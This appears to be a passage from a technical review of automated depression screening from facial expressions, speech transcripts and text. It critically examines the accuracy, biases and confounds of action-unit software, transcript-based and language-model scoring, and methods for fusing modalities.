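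Results for brow tension and other negative expressions conflict. The review of reviews links depression to more frowning and more activity in the corrugator, the muscle that lowers the brow. But Song and colleagues also cite research in which depressed people showed fewer negative expressions as well as fewer positive ones. Man and colleagues found no clear difference in AU4 (brow lowering) between patients with and without suicidal thoughts.

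In the lower face, two early studies, led by Jeffrey Cohn and Jeffrey Girard, found less AU12 (raised lip corners, as in a smile) and AU15 (lowered lip corners) but more AU14 (tightened lip corners, linked to contempt) when depression was severe. The drop in AU15 is surprising, since the review of reviews associates depression with sad expressions and downturned mouths. *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode* offers social withdrawal as an explanation. On this view, depressed people make fewer expressions that draw others in and more that keep them at a distance, such as contempt. A sad face can invite comfort, so it would become rarer along with the smile.

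In *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment*, interviewers showed fewer smiles combining AU6 and AU12 when speaking to suicidal participants. People tend to return smiles, so a participant's flat expression could partly be a response to an interviewer who smiles less.

Some patterns linked to depression in one set of recordings also disappear in another. Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *EDA*, looked for a lowered head in two collections of videos, D-Vlog and LMVD. In D-Vlog, they found it at least once in 93% of the recordings labelled depressed and 82% of the rest. In LMVD, they found it in 22% of each group. A model that learned from D-Vlog to treat a lowered head as a sign of depression could not use it to tell the two groups apart in LMVD.

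### What the face adds to speech and text

Early results from facial movements alone looked promising. Cohn's group detected depression with 79% accuracy, according to *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression*.

In *AudiFace*, Flores, Tlachac and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of facial measurement on DAIC-WOZ. They trained separate models on the answers to each of 15 of Ellie's questions, such as how the participant was doing today. At every time step, a model received 136 numbers for landmarks, 12 for gaze or 14 for action units. Some models used only the face, while others added the audio and the transcript.

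Face-only models averaged an F1 score of 0.64 with landmarks, 0.64 with gaze and about 0.60 with action units. Flagging everyone would score about 0.44. The researchers named gaze as the most valuable facial signal, although action units gave the best face-only result on more questions than gaze did.

Adding facial data to speech and text made almost no difference. Averaged over all 15 questions, the published scores are 0.71 without facial data and 0.71 for each of the four versions of AudiFace, the model that includes it. Flores and colleagues emphasise that AudiFace beat a model without facial data on 13 of the 15 questions, but this count uses whichever version did best on each question.

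Even these scores are uncertain. Each test set had about 20 people, only five or six of them depressed, so one changed prediction could move the F1 score by several points. Flores and colleagues also trained every model ten times and averaged the five best results, so all the scores are higher than a typical run would give.

Newer work has not established that facial data are useful for screening. Many recent models skip action units and learn directly from images of the face. The best one that Wu, Huo and colleagues trained has a root mean square error of 6.6 points on the Beck Depression Inventory-II, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. That equals the best published result on the same recordings, but the error is larger than the whole "mild" band, which covers six points, from 14 to 19. The test set had just 50 videos. In SIGMA, the system from the first section, video alone had almost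 no predictive value.

### How accurately software codes action units

Measurement error may be part of the problem. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (Namba, Sato and colleagues, 2021) compared three programs with human coders. OpenFace had a mean AUC of 0.81 on posed expressions but 0.72 on conversations among 96 adults, which are closer to a screening interview. In conversation, AU12 was the only unit with an AUC above 0.80. OpenFace also tended to report AU14 together with AU12, even when human coders did not. Since the early studies found that these two units change in opposite directions in depression, this error could obscure a real difference or create a false one.

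The commercial program FaceReader has a similar weakness. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, found that it agreed moderately with human coders on posed expressions. It performed best for AUs 1, 5, 9, 17 and 27, none of which is among the six that matter most here.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the recordings. The table gives F1 scores from Wu, Huo and colleagues' tests of three free programs.

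| Test recordings | Setting | OpenFace 2.0 | OpenFace 3.0 | Py-Feat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | Controlled | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| DISFA | Controlled | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| CK+ | Controlled | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| CASME2 | Controlled | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| RAF-AU | Everyday | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| AFFW-AU | Everyday | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Scores vary partly because the test collections label different units and because F1 tends to be lower when a movement is rare. But the programs' ranking also changes from one collection to another, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. Wu, Huo and colleagues were comparing their own toolkit with its competitors, and it came first on five of the six collections.

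Even for AU12, video estimates are a rough measure of muscle activity. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* compared these estimates with recordings from electrodes over the smiling muscle while people reacted to others' expressions. The software captured at most about 25% of the variation in muscle activity. The smiles were faint, though, and broad ones should be easier to detect.

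### Speech, lighting and head position

Talking moves the same muscles as smiling and frowning. An "ee" sound stretches the lips sideways, and "p" and "m" press them together. A high average for a mouth movement can therefore mean that someone talked a lot. SIGMA averages the face measurements over the participant's utterances, so most of its facial data were recorded while the participant was talking. Researchers could reduce the problem by analysing speaking and listening separately.

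Lighting and camera position change the values too. The software infers movement from edges in the image, and a shadow can create or hide an edge. When the head tips forward, the brows look lower and closer to the eyes, which can resemble AU4. Depressed people look down more often, so a model could score posture as brow tension. A laptop camera below the face would distort the image differently from one at eye level.

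Developers have worked for years on detecting action units under different recording conditions. *FERA 2017* was a competition to detect them from several camera angles, and Hu and colleagues trained OpenFace 3.0 on varied lighting, head positions and video quality. Varied training should make the program more reliable in new settings, but a clinic would still need to test it with its own cameras.

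### Accuracy by age, sex and skin tone

Wrinkles can look like expressions. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* describes a Korean study in which OpenFace detected several action units in older people keeping a neutral face. Glasses, which older people wear more often, can also hide the area around the eyes, according to *Remembering past emotions*. OpenFace can adjust its estimates to each person's usual appearance, which should help with permanent wrinkles but could also remove part of a frown that lasts the whole interview.

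An early competition, *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), found no significant differences in accuracy by age or sex. Its oldest age group was everyone aged 40 or over, so this is limited reassurance for screening older adults. One of the two programs with published figures had an accuracy of 0.78 for people under 20 and 0.84 for those over 40. Children's faces may be harder to code, since the main tools were trained mostly on adult faces, according to *Hugging Rain Man* (2024).

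The evidence on sex is somewhat better. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found that OpenFace was about equally accurate for men and women on AU6 and AU12 across 24,600 expert-coded images. The study did not compare accuracy by sex for the other units.

Skin tone is the largest gap in the evidence. *SynPAIN* (2025) ran FaceReader on computer-generated faces and found that its performance varied with skin tone, age and gender, and that its failure rate differed between ethnic groups. Artificial faces may not behave like real ones, however. Other studies tested software that names whole expressions, such as "happy", not action units:

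- Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, found that only about 2% of the faces in a widely used collection had dark skin. F1 scores differed between skin-tone groups by up to 0.08.
- *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* found that FaceReader classified 100% of white faces correctly but only 85% of East Asian ones. The two groups came from different photo collections, which may explain some of the gap.

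More varied training data can help. *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022), which describes a commercial toolkit, reports gains of about 8–9% over the previous version for African and South Asian faces in a varied set of test videos. But software also reflects the judgements of the people who label its training data. In *From Deception to Perception* (2025), which used deepfakes to study bias in pain ratings, online raters gave white faces higher scores than black faces for AU4 and AU7. Trained FACS coders may be less biased, but similar errors in their labels would make a detector report more brow tension in some groups than in others.

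### Movement and emotion

Even perfect coding would not show what a movement means. A lowered brow (AU4) can be a sign of distress, but *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* treated AU4 and AU7 (tightened eyelids) as signs of concentration. Someone thinking through a difficult question may therefore look much like someone who feels low.

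Smiles are also ambiguous, because people smile out of politeness. *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms* studied people at high risk of psychosis and found that those who looked happier tended to have more trouble with motivation and pleasure, but the link was weak and not significant after correction for multiple tests. *Facial expressions and emotional experience during social interaction in autism and schizophrenia* found a relationship between expression and reported feeling in autistic people but not in people with schizophrenia. Neither study was about depression, but a depressed person who smiles politely through an interview could easily get a low depression score from a model that relies on AU12.

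## Text: what the transcript reveals

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) notes that text has tended to give the best results of the three modalities, even though a transcript leaves out the voice and the face. An experiment in the paper helps explain why. Before the text can be analysed, software has to transcribe the recording and convert the words into numbers.

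### From recording to transcript

Older speech recognition programs combined separate models of sounds, pronunciation and word order. Current ones use a single neural network that maps sound directly to words. The usual measure of their mistakes is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaces with other words, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number the person actually said. If the program transcribes "I have not been sleeping well" as "I have been sleeping well", it has dropped one word in six, so the WER is 17%. Dropping "been" would give the same WER but leave the meaning intact.

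The best transcription programs have a word error rate (WER) of around 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). OpenAI's widely used Whisper had a WER of about 9.2% on the recordings in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026). Such programs also sometimes insert phrases that nobody said, and their errors can distort hesitations, self-references and emotional words, all of which text models may use.

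The shared recordings have this problem too. E-DAIC comes with automatic transcripts. Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models*, compared several of them with the audio and found that some questions and some answers were missing. Whisper's transcripts were more complete, but they still lacked some answers where the audio was poor and sometimes repeated phrases such as "That's not true" several times in a row. A model that counts words would treat each repetition as another negative statement.

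Random transcription errors may do little harm in a long conversation, because people return to the same subjects. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), a word error rate (WER) of about 12% barely affected how well a model recognised emotion from text. Errors are more worrying when they affect some patients more than others. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of thought disorder, found more transcription errors for people whose speech was more disorganised, although the correlation was weak (0.24). A clinic could check for this by measuring the WER separately for people who screen positive and negative on a questionnaire.

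### Word counts and sentiment

The simplest text models count words. A common program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), compares each word with a dictionary of categories, such as sadness or first-person pronouns, and calculates the percentage of words in each. In "I just feel tired and I can't sleep", two of the eight words are "I", so the first-person score is 25%. Sentiment scores similarly compare the numbers of positive and negative words.

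Another method, TF-IDF, needs no dictionary. It gives more weight to words that few transcripts contain:

weight = uses in this transcript × log(all transcripts / transcripts containing the word)

If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain "insomnia", each use of the word counts for 4.6, while a word that appears in every transcript counts for 0. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then learns how much each word's score should raise or lower the estimated probability of depression.

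Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, tested word counts on 1,108 recorded visits to primary care clinics near Seattle. Of the patients, 253 had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Few had come about depression, which makes this a more realistic test than an interview about mood. Visits with depressed patients contained fewer positive words and more sad ones, and the patients referred to themselves more. But the differences were tiny. First-person words made up 6.92% of depressed patients' speech and 6.53% of other patients' speech, a difference of about four words per visit.

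The recordings of these visits date from 2002 to 2006, and their automatic transcription had a word error rate (WER) of 45.2%. Chen and colleagues think this figure overstates the true error, partly because the manual transcripts contained placeholders for names. The table compares the AUCs of three methods on these visits. The language model in the last row was not trained on the recordings.

| Method | Patient's words | Clinician's words | Both |
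|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC word counts | 0.557 | 0.534 | 0.742 |
| Averaged sentence embeddings | 0.720 | 0.711 | 0.740 |
| Large language model | 0.736 | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Word counts did little better than guessing when taken from one speaker's words, but almost as well as the language model when taken from both speakers' words. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two speakers' signals are additive, but their published averages cast doubt on this. Positive words make up about 13% of the patients' speech but less than 3% of the combined transcripts. Since patients do over 40% of the talking, the combined figure should exceed 5% even if clinicians never used a positive word. The word counts were apparently not calculated the same way for each version of the transcripts, so the 0.742 result needs confirmation.

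### Sentence embeddings

Word counts ignore context, so "I'm not sad" still adds to the count of sad words. Sentence embeddings can capture more of the meaning because a pretrained language model gives similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. For example, "I can't get out of bed" and "mornings are impossible" can get similar numbers even though they share no words.

Chen and colleagues cut each transcript into pieces of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged the pieces' embeddings to represent the whole transcript. An average visit has about 19 pieces, so a piece containing one remark about feeling hopeless contributes only about a nineteenth of the average.

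A model can instead process the passages in order and learn which ones matter most. A recurrent neural network updates a running summary after each passage, and an attention mechanism combines the summaries:

r = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₜhₜ

Here h₁ to hₜ are the summaries after each of the t passages, a₁ to aₜ are weights that add up to 1, and r represents the whole transcript. Attention can give most of the weight to one revealing answer, whereas simple averaging weights every passage equally.

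Evidence is mixed on whether more complex models outperform simpler ones. One study reviewed in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a maximum F1 score of 0.58 with embeddings alone and an average of 0.72 after adding a recurrent network. But on the primary care visits, ModernBERT, which processes up to 4,096 tokens at once, had an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.740 for simple averaging. Chen and colleagues suggest that long, varied conversations dilute the signal. A shortage of training data could also explain ModernBERT's lower score, since a large network has far more parameters to fit than a simple classifier and each training run used fewer than 900 visits.

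*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech* (Emden, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared text and sound from the same recordings. Once a week, an app prompted 284 German-speaking adults to talk for one to three minutes about how they had felt in the past week. Models used the resulting 3,151 voice diaries to predict scores on the 63-point Beck Depression Inventory (BDI).

| Input | Mean absolute error | R² |
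|---|---|---|
| None (average score for everyone) | 6.24 | −0.01 |
| Speech timing and simple word statistics | 5.83 | −0.09 |
| Best audio embedding | 5.54 | 0.06 |
| TF-IDF | 5.23 | 0.19 |
| Best single text embedding | 4.65 | 0.34 |
| Two text embeddings combined | 4.37 | 0.41 |

Embeddings predicted scores clearly better than weighted word counts here, and both did better than voice. But the best single embedding reduced the average error by only about a quarter compared with always guessing the average score. Among participants with a history of major depression, the best R² (the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for) fell to 0.20, so part of the overall result came from telling patients and healthy controls apart. Models trained to follow individuals over time were barely better than chance at detecting a worsening of 3 or 5 points.

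Emden and colleagues altered the transcripts and retrained the models to find out what the embeddings depended on. Accuracy fell most when they removed the content words, leaving only words such as "and", "I" and "not". It fell less when they scrambled the word order, and least when they replaced each word with its dictionary form. Subject matter therefore contributes most, but grammar and style also contribute.

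Some of that subject matter has little to do with symptoms. The average BDI score was 12.9 for diaries about distress and treatment and 2.0 for diaries about working in a school, which came from only 45 people. A model trained on these diaries could learn to treat talk of lessons and reports as a sign of good mental health, and so miss depression in a teacher.

### Asking a language model for PHQ-8 scores

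A large language model can score a transcript without any training on depression recordings. Ishikawa and Duke gave transcripts of the E-DAIC interviews to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, score each PHQ-8 item from 0 to 3, add up the scores, estimate the probability of depression and summarise the evidence.

The language model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.825 across all 275 participants. A network that Ishikawa and Duke trained on text embeddings reached only 0.647. The comparison is not quite fair, because the language model's transcripts included the prompts of the interviewer, Ellie, and such prompts can reveal who is depressed. The probabilities also seem to have been too low, since the best cut-off for separating the groups was about 0.15, which gave a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.73.

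*DepressLLM* (2025) describes another way to get a probability. Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Adding up those at or above the cut-off gives the probability of a positive screen:

P(positive) = p(10) + p(11) + … + p(27)

The range goes up to 27 because DepressLLM was trained on PHQ-9 scores. This method separates borderline cases from clear ones. A person whose most likely score is 10 might have a P(positive) of 0.55 or 0.95, depending on how the remaining probability is spread across the other scores.

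Language models can also prepare the text for another model. Sadeghi and colleagues used one to delete unanswered questions and summarise anything that might relate to depression, then trained a separate model to predict PHQ-8 totals. Their best version had a mean absolute error of 2.85 points. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, a language model answered 23 questions about each transcript, including eight on clinical symptoms. A clinician can check each answer against the transcript, which isn't possible with a single probability.

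But item scores can look more exact than they are. They depend on how often each problem occurred, which people rarely say in an interview. If someone mentions sleeping badly, the language model's score is a guess at whether this happened on several days or nearly every day. Interviews can cover periods other than the questionnaire's two weeks, as *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* points out, so an account of depression five years ago could raise today's score. The scores may also depend heavily on the model. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (October 2026) reached the conclusion in its title by putting PHQ-8 items to language models about interviews from DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC.

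Chen and colleagues used the same 120-billion-parameter model on the primary care visits. At their chosen cut-off, it flagged about 470 of the 1,108 patients, including 187 of the 253 who were depressed. They compare its sensitivity of 74% with an estimate of about 50% for primary care doctors. But the figures they cite imply that doctors identify only about 26% of patients as depressed, while the model flagged 42%. Flagging more patients catches more cases, so this comparison does not show that the model is better at identifying who is depressed. They also chose the cut-off using the same patients they tested it on.

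A model using only the clinician's words reached an AUC of 0.743, slightly higher than one using only the patient's. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians unconsciously mirror depressed patients' language. A simpler possibility is that many clinicians already knew or suspected that the patient was depressed and asked about it. In that case, the model is partly detecting the clinician's suspicion, and it would add least for patients whose depression clinicians overlook.

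### Accuracy across studies

The broadest estimate for text comes from Fisher and colleagues, who reviewed 123 publications and pooled one result from each of 50 datasets. They excluded studies based only on social media. Pooled accuracy was 0.80 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.83), but balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78).

One reason for the gap is that accuracy is a poor measure when few people have the condition. One study in the review used a model to detect depression from the emails of 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had the diagnosis. The model's accuracy was 0.925, but flagging nobody would have given an accuracy of about 0.97. The model's specificity was 0.95 and its sensitivity only 0.13, so its balanced accuracy was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

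The two pooled figures also come from different sets of studies. Fisher and colleagues pooled accuracy from 43 studies and balanced accuracy from 16, so some of the gap may reflect which studies published enough detail. The balanced accuracy of 0.71 is the better guide to screening because it gives equal weight to the rates of missed cases and false alarms, but it may still be too high because the review took the best model from each study.

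These figures are from the 2025 preprint of the review, which has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026). Ishikawa and Duke report that 73 of the 131 performance estimates in the published version use DAIC or a dataset derived from it. Taking one result per dataset keeps the DAIC interviews from dominating the pooled accuracy.

*Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used stricter criteria, accepting only PHQ-9 scores or clinical diagnoses as labels and excluding studies that relied entirely on public datasets. That left 15 models from 11 studies. The pooled correlation between predictions and labels was 0.605, roughly equivalent to a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 each. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.140 to 0.851. By the same conversion,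 sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.95, so the pooled average is a poor guide to how well a new system would work.

The two reviews differ on which kind of text feature works best. In the preprint by Fisher and colleagues, dictionary-based features had the highest accuracy, at 0.86, but only five studies used them. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang found a correlation of 0.741 for embeddings and 0.514 for traditional features. Three of their five embedding results come from one Thai study. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang treat these as separate groups of 80 people, but Fisher and colleagues list only 80 participants for the whole study, so the three results may not be independent.

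The correlation was also higher for models trained on clinicians' diagnoses (0.688) than for those trained on self-report (0.500). Clinical labels may be more accurate, but studies that use them often compare diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers, which is easier than separating people on either side of a PHQ-9 cut-off, many of whom have similar symptoms.

In the meta-regressions of Fisher and colleagues, only the source of the text significantly explained differences between studies. Accuracy was 0.84 for clinical interviews, 0.75 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.70 for conversations with therapists, although the last figure comes from two studies. Models seem to do best when people have been asked about their symptoms.

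### The symptom-density experiment

Ishikawa and Duke compared E-DAIC passages in which a participant talked a lot about symptoms with passages in which the same participant hardly mentioned them. The participant's PHQ-8 score is the same for both, so a model that measured a stable trait should give them about the same score.

A smaller language model, GPT-OSS-20B, selected the passages. It rated each piece of a participant's speech from 0, for no depression-related content, to 3, for strong or repeated content about the participant's own symptoms. It also labelled each remark as being about the speaker, someone else or people in general, or as a denial. Ishikawa and Duke set these rules in advance and discarded pieces in the middle category. Each participant needed at least 10 seconds of speech in each of the two remaining categories. All 275 participants qualified for the text comparison,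 and 132 had usable passages for both text and audio.

For each participant, the researchers subtracted the model's probability of depression on the symptom-light passages from its probability on the symptom-dense ones:

Δ = p(dense) − p(light)

Text scores were on average 0.422 higher on the dense passages than on the light ones, while audio scores barely changed (−0.004). Among the 132 participants with both kinds of data, text scores rose by an average of 0.409 more than audio scores.

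To check whether chance could explain this, Ishikawa and Duke randomly reversed the signs of participants' text–audio differences and recalculated the average, 5,000 times. If the two modalities were equally sensitive to symptom talk, the real average should be similar to the random ones, but it was far larger (p = 0.0002). They repeated the training with five random seeds and got the same pattern each time.

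The shift is too large to have come only from the 86 of 275 participants who had screened positive. Even if all 86 text scores had risen from 0 to 1, the average shift would be just 0.31. The scores of people who had screened negative on the PHQ-8 must therefore have risen too, by at least 0.16 on average. Talking about symptoms made the text model more likely to flag these people as depressed.

The flat audio scores could mean that the audio model measures something in the voice that does not depend on the topic. But a model that had learned almost nothing would also score both passages similarly, and audio alone was a weak predictor in the voice diaries. The selection method also favours a large difference, because a language model chose the passages by their words, not their sound. Ishikawa and Duke accept that other selection rules could change the size of the effect.

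### Symptom talk as evidence

On a favourable reading of this result, the text model uses what patients say about their symptoms, as a clinician does. Depression is defined largely by experiences that only the patient can describe, such as guilt or loss of interest, and someone who talks at length about not sleeping has provided real evidence. Ishikawa and Duke call such a signal clinically meaningful, but distinguish it from finding subtle markers that work whatever the topic.

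A sceptical reading is that the model only recovers what a direct question would reveal. If an interview has to cover sleep, mood and energy before the model works, the eight questions of the PHQ-8 are quicker, and they produce the score the model is meant to match. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) applies this criticism to interviews that go through the diagnostic symptoms one by one. A language model that scores such a transcript is partly restating answers to the questions that define the label.

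Both readings fit the experiment, and which one matters depends on the use. A text model that relies on people talking about their symptoms adds little if they are willing to fill in a questionnaire. It could be a convenient alternative where a conversation happens anyway, such as at a doctor's appointment, or where patients rarely complete questionnaires, but it would have to work on conversations that weren't designed to bring out symptoms.

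Those conversations still contain some signal. In the "Mirror" study, a language model also analysed life-history interviews, which did not ask about symptoms. It correctly identified fatigue in someone who mentioned being chronically tired when asked about life's challenges. In the primary care visits, the first 128 tokens of the patient's speech, usually less than a minute, gave an AUC of 0.675, which is better than chance but too low for screening on its own.

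*DepressionAgent* (2026) removed every sentence containing a depression-related term from the transcripts of the D-Vlog video blogs, and its system kept much of its accuracy. But the system still had the sound and video, so the test does not show how much the remaining text contributed. People can also describe a symptom without using such terms.

### When people conceal symptoms or nobody asks

A language model may underrate symptoms that don't come up in an interview. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity* (2025) found that a model's ratings of people at high risk of schizophrenia were close to clinicians' when the interview covered symptoms systematically. In open interviews where patients did not mention their symptoms, the model tended to rate them too low, particularly emotional symptoms and psychotic ones such as unusual beliefs.

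Deliberate concealment is harder to study, because people who hide symptoms in an interview may also hide them on the questionnaire. A correct detection would then look like a false alarm when compared with the questionnaire, so researchers would need another source, such as a thorough clinical assessment, reports from relatives or a later diagnosis.

Style could help where content does not, because people probably control their pronouns and grammar less carefully than what they disclose. But in the primary care visits, the difference in first-person words was far too small to identify an affected individual. A low text score is most informative when the person has had a real chance to talk about how they feel. If mood, sleep and energy never came up, it is safer to treat the result as missing and ask about them.

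## Combining speech, face and text in one model

Adding voice and facial data to a text model helps only if they add information that the words do not contain. For example, someone may describe a good week in a slow, flat voice, which a model with only the transcript would miss. Software can combine the modalities' features before making a prediction (early fusion), or make a separate prediction from each modality and then combine the predictions (late fusion). A neural network can also relate the modalities moment by moment, usually through cross-attention.

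### Early fusion

Early fusion puts the features of every modality into one long list, and a single model learns from the whole list:

x = [t, s, v]
p = f(x)

Here t, s and v are the text, speech and face features, f is the model and p is the probability of a positive screen. Because the model receives all three sets of features at once, it can learn interactions between them. It might learn that cheerful words count for less when the voice is flat.

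Early fusion joins the features from all modalities into one list, and its main weakness is that modalities have very different numbers of features. *Multimodal Mental Health Digital Biomarker Analysis From Remote Interviews* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2024) had only 73 participants, but its transcript embedding had more than 8,000 numbers and its voice and face embeddings had 1,024 each. With so many features and so few people, some features will match the labels by chance. Early fusion did significantly worse than late fusion in this study, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the combined list.

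A few useful measurements can also have little effect on a model's predictions when they are mixed with thousands of others. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) chose late fusion for this reason in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* They were combining 24 measurements of conversational timing, such as how long a participant took to answer, with voice and text embeddings of 1,024 numbers each.

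### Late fusion

Late fusion trains one model per modality and combines only their outputs, often as a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose the text model gives a probability of 0.7, the speech model 0.4 and the face model 0.5, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.42 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.59

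If the camera fails, the system can drop the video and divide the other two weights by their sum, 0.9, so that they add up to 1 again:

(0.42 + 0.12) / 0.9 = 0.60

Without the video, the score rises only from 0.59 to 0.60, because the face had little weight. Treating the missing video as a probability of zero would have lowered the score to 0.54. At a cut-off of 0.60, even the small rise would change this person's result from negative to positive, so developers need to check the cut-off for each set of modalities the system might receive.

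Late fusion misses interactions between speech, face and text. If speech has a weight of 0.3 and its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the combined score rises by 0.06, whatever the person said. The weights also mean little if the models' probabilities are spread over different ranges. A speech model whose outputs all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 will have almost no influence on who screens positive, even with a large weight.

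### Cross-attention

Cross-attention keeps the timing of the recording, so a network can link a pause to the facial movement that accompanied it. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2022) believe *D-vlog* was the first paper to use cross-attention to detect depression. For each second of a video blog, they had 25 measurements of the sound and 136 coordinates of facial landmarks. One network turned the sound measurements into a sequence of vectors, and another did the same for the facial coordinates.

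The cross-attention layer then computes a query from each vector in the speech sequence, and a key and a value from each vector in the face sequence. A query and a key that fit together give a high score. The layer turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and the softmax function turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one moment of speech has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three moments of video, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first moment of video supplies two-thirds of the facial information that the network attaches to that moment of speech.

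A second layer does the reverse, taking queries from the face and keys and values from the speech. Yoon and colleagues' model joins the two results and passes them through further layers to classify the video.

Cross-attention requires many parameters. With vectors of 256 numbers, the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values contain about 197,000 parameters, and attention in two directions needs about 393,000. A weighted average of three modalities has only two free parameters, because the weights must sum to one. DAIC-WOZ has only 107 training interviews, which is very few for fitting hundreds of thousands of parameters. In SIGMA, cross-attention produced no measurable improvement.

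A missing modality is also harder to handle, because the cross-attention layer then lacks an input. *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities* (2025) describes a model that uses cross-attention when sound and video are both present, passes on whichever is available when one is missing, and uses the transcript when both are missing.

### Combined models and their best single modality

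The most informative comparison is between a combined model and its own best single modality, which the table gives for four studies. Jiang and colleagues recorded interviews over Zoom, and *DepressionAgent* used the D-Vlog video blogs. Kang and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ, as did *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025).

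| Study | Sample and split | Reference standard | Best single modality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 73 people, five-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times | MINI, PHQ-9 or GAD-7 | AUC 0.68–0.75 | AUC 0.72–0.82 |
| Weber and colleagues | 189 people, 47 in the test set | PHQ-8 | AUC 0.60 | AUC 0.88 |
| Kang and colleagues | 180 people, 45 in the test set | PHQ-8 | Macro-F1 0.631 | Macro-F1 0.669 |
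| *DepressionAgent* | 885 videos, no training on them | Annotators' judgement | Accuracy 89.6% | Accuracy 92.4% |

All four combined models did better, but the reasons for the gains are less clear.

In the Zoom interviews, heart rate was the strongest single modality overall. Software estimated it from slight colour changes in the skin. The combined model took a majority vote among the single-modality models that had performed better than chance on part of the training data. Its AUC was 0.82 for any recent psychiatric disorder, 0.77 for past or current major depression, 0.82 for a PHQ-9 score above 10 and 0.72 for a GAD-7 score above 10. These figures do not show how well speech, face and text would perform without heart rate.

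The heart-rate result may also partly reflect the length of the interview. Jiang and colleagues padded shorter recordings to match the longest, divided each one into four recurring states, and used the time spent in each state as a feature. One of the states was the padding, so these features indicate how long the original recording was. The sessions included the MINI, which takes longer when someone reports symptoms. The researchers removed the MINI from the audio and transcripts but do not describe doing the same for the video.

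Weber and colleagues report the largest gain in the table, and it is the hardest to explain. Their third input, which they call structured clinical information, consists of 550 measurements, 543 from the audio and seven from the transcript, so the model had no medical history or other outside information. Used alone, the text gave an AUC of 0.60, these measurements 0.57 and the audio 0.42, which is worse than guessing. If the three models' scores were roughly normally distributed and their errors unrelated, the best weighting would give an AUC of only about 0.64.

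A higher figure is possible if the models' errors cancel out. But the audio and the table together reached 0.84, even though both mostly describe the same sound and models using them should tend to make similar errors. The single-modality models may have been unusually poor, or the combined model may have differed from them in ways other than its inputs.

These AUCs come from a test set of only 14 depressed people and 33 controls. According to the published rates, the combined model identified 8 of the depressed people and the text model identified 7. Most of the improvement was in false alarms, which fell from 10 with the text model to 3 with the combined model. The combined model identified all seven depressed men but only one of the seven depressed women. Weber and colleagues have not tested it on people from another source.

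### Gains from extra capacity

A combined model usually has more parameters, more processing steps or more separate predictions to average than the single-modality model it is compared with. Any of these could improve accuracy even if the added modality provides no new information. For example, accuracy on the German voice diaries improved when Emden and colleagues combined two embeddings of the same transcripts.

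*DepressionAgent* may be another example. Its language-model agents generate arguments for and against depression, once from the transcript and once from the sound and video, and then reconcile the two assessments. After this stage, which used all three modalities, accuracy was 89.6%, the same as with text alone. It rose to 92.4% after a final step, in which the system rechecks every video it has rated as low risk, using only the transcript. This step corrected 35 predictions and made 10 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 25 that accounts for the whole increase.

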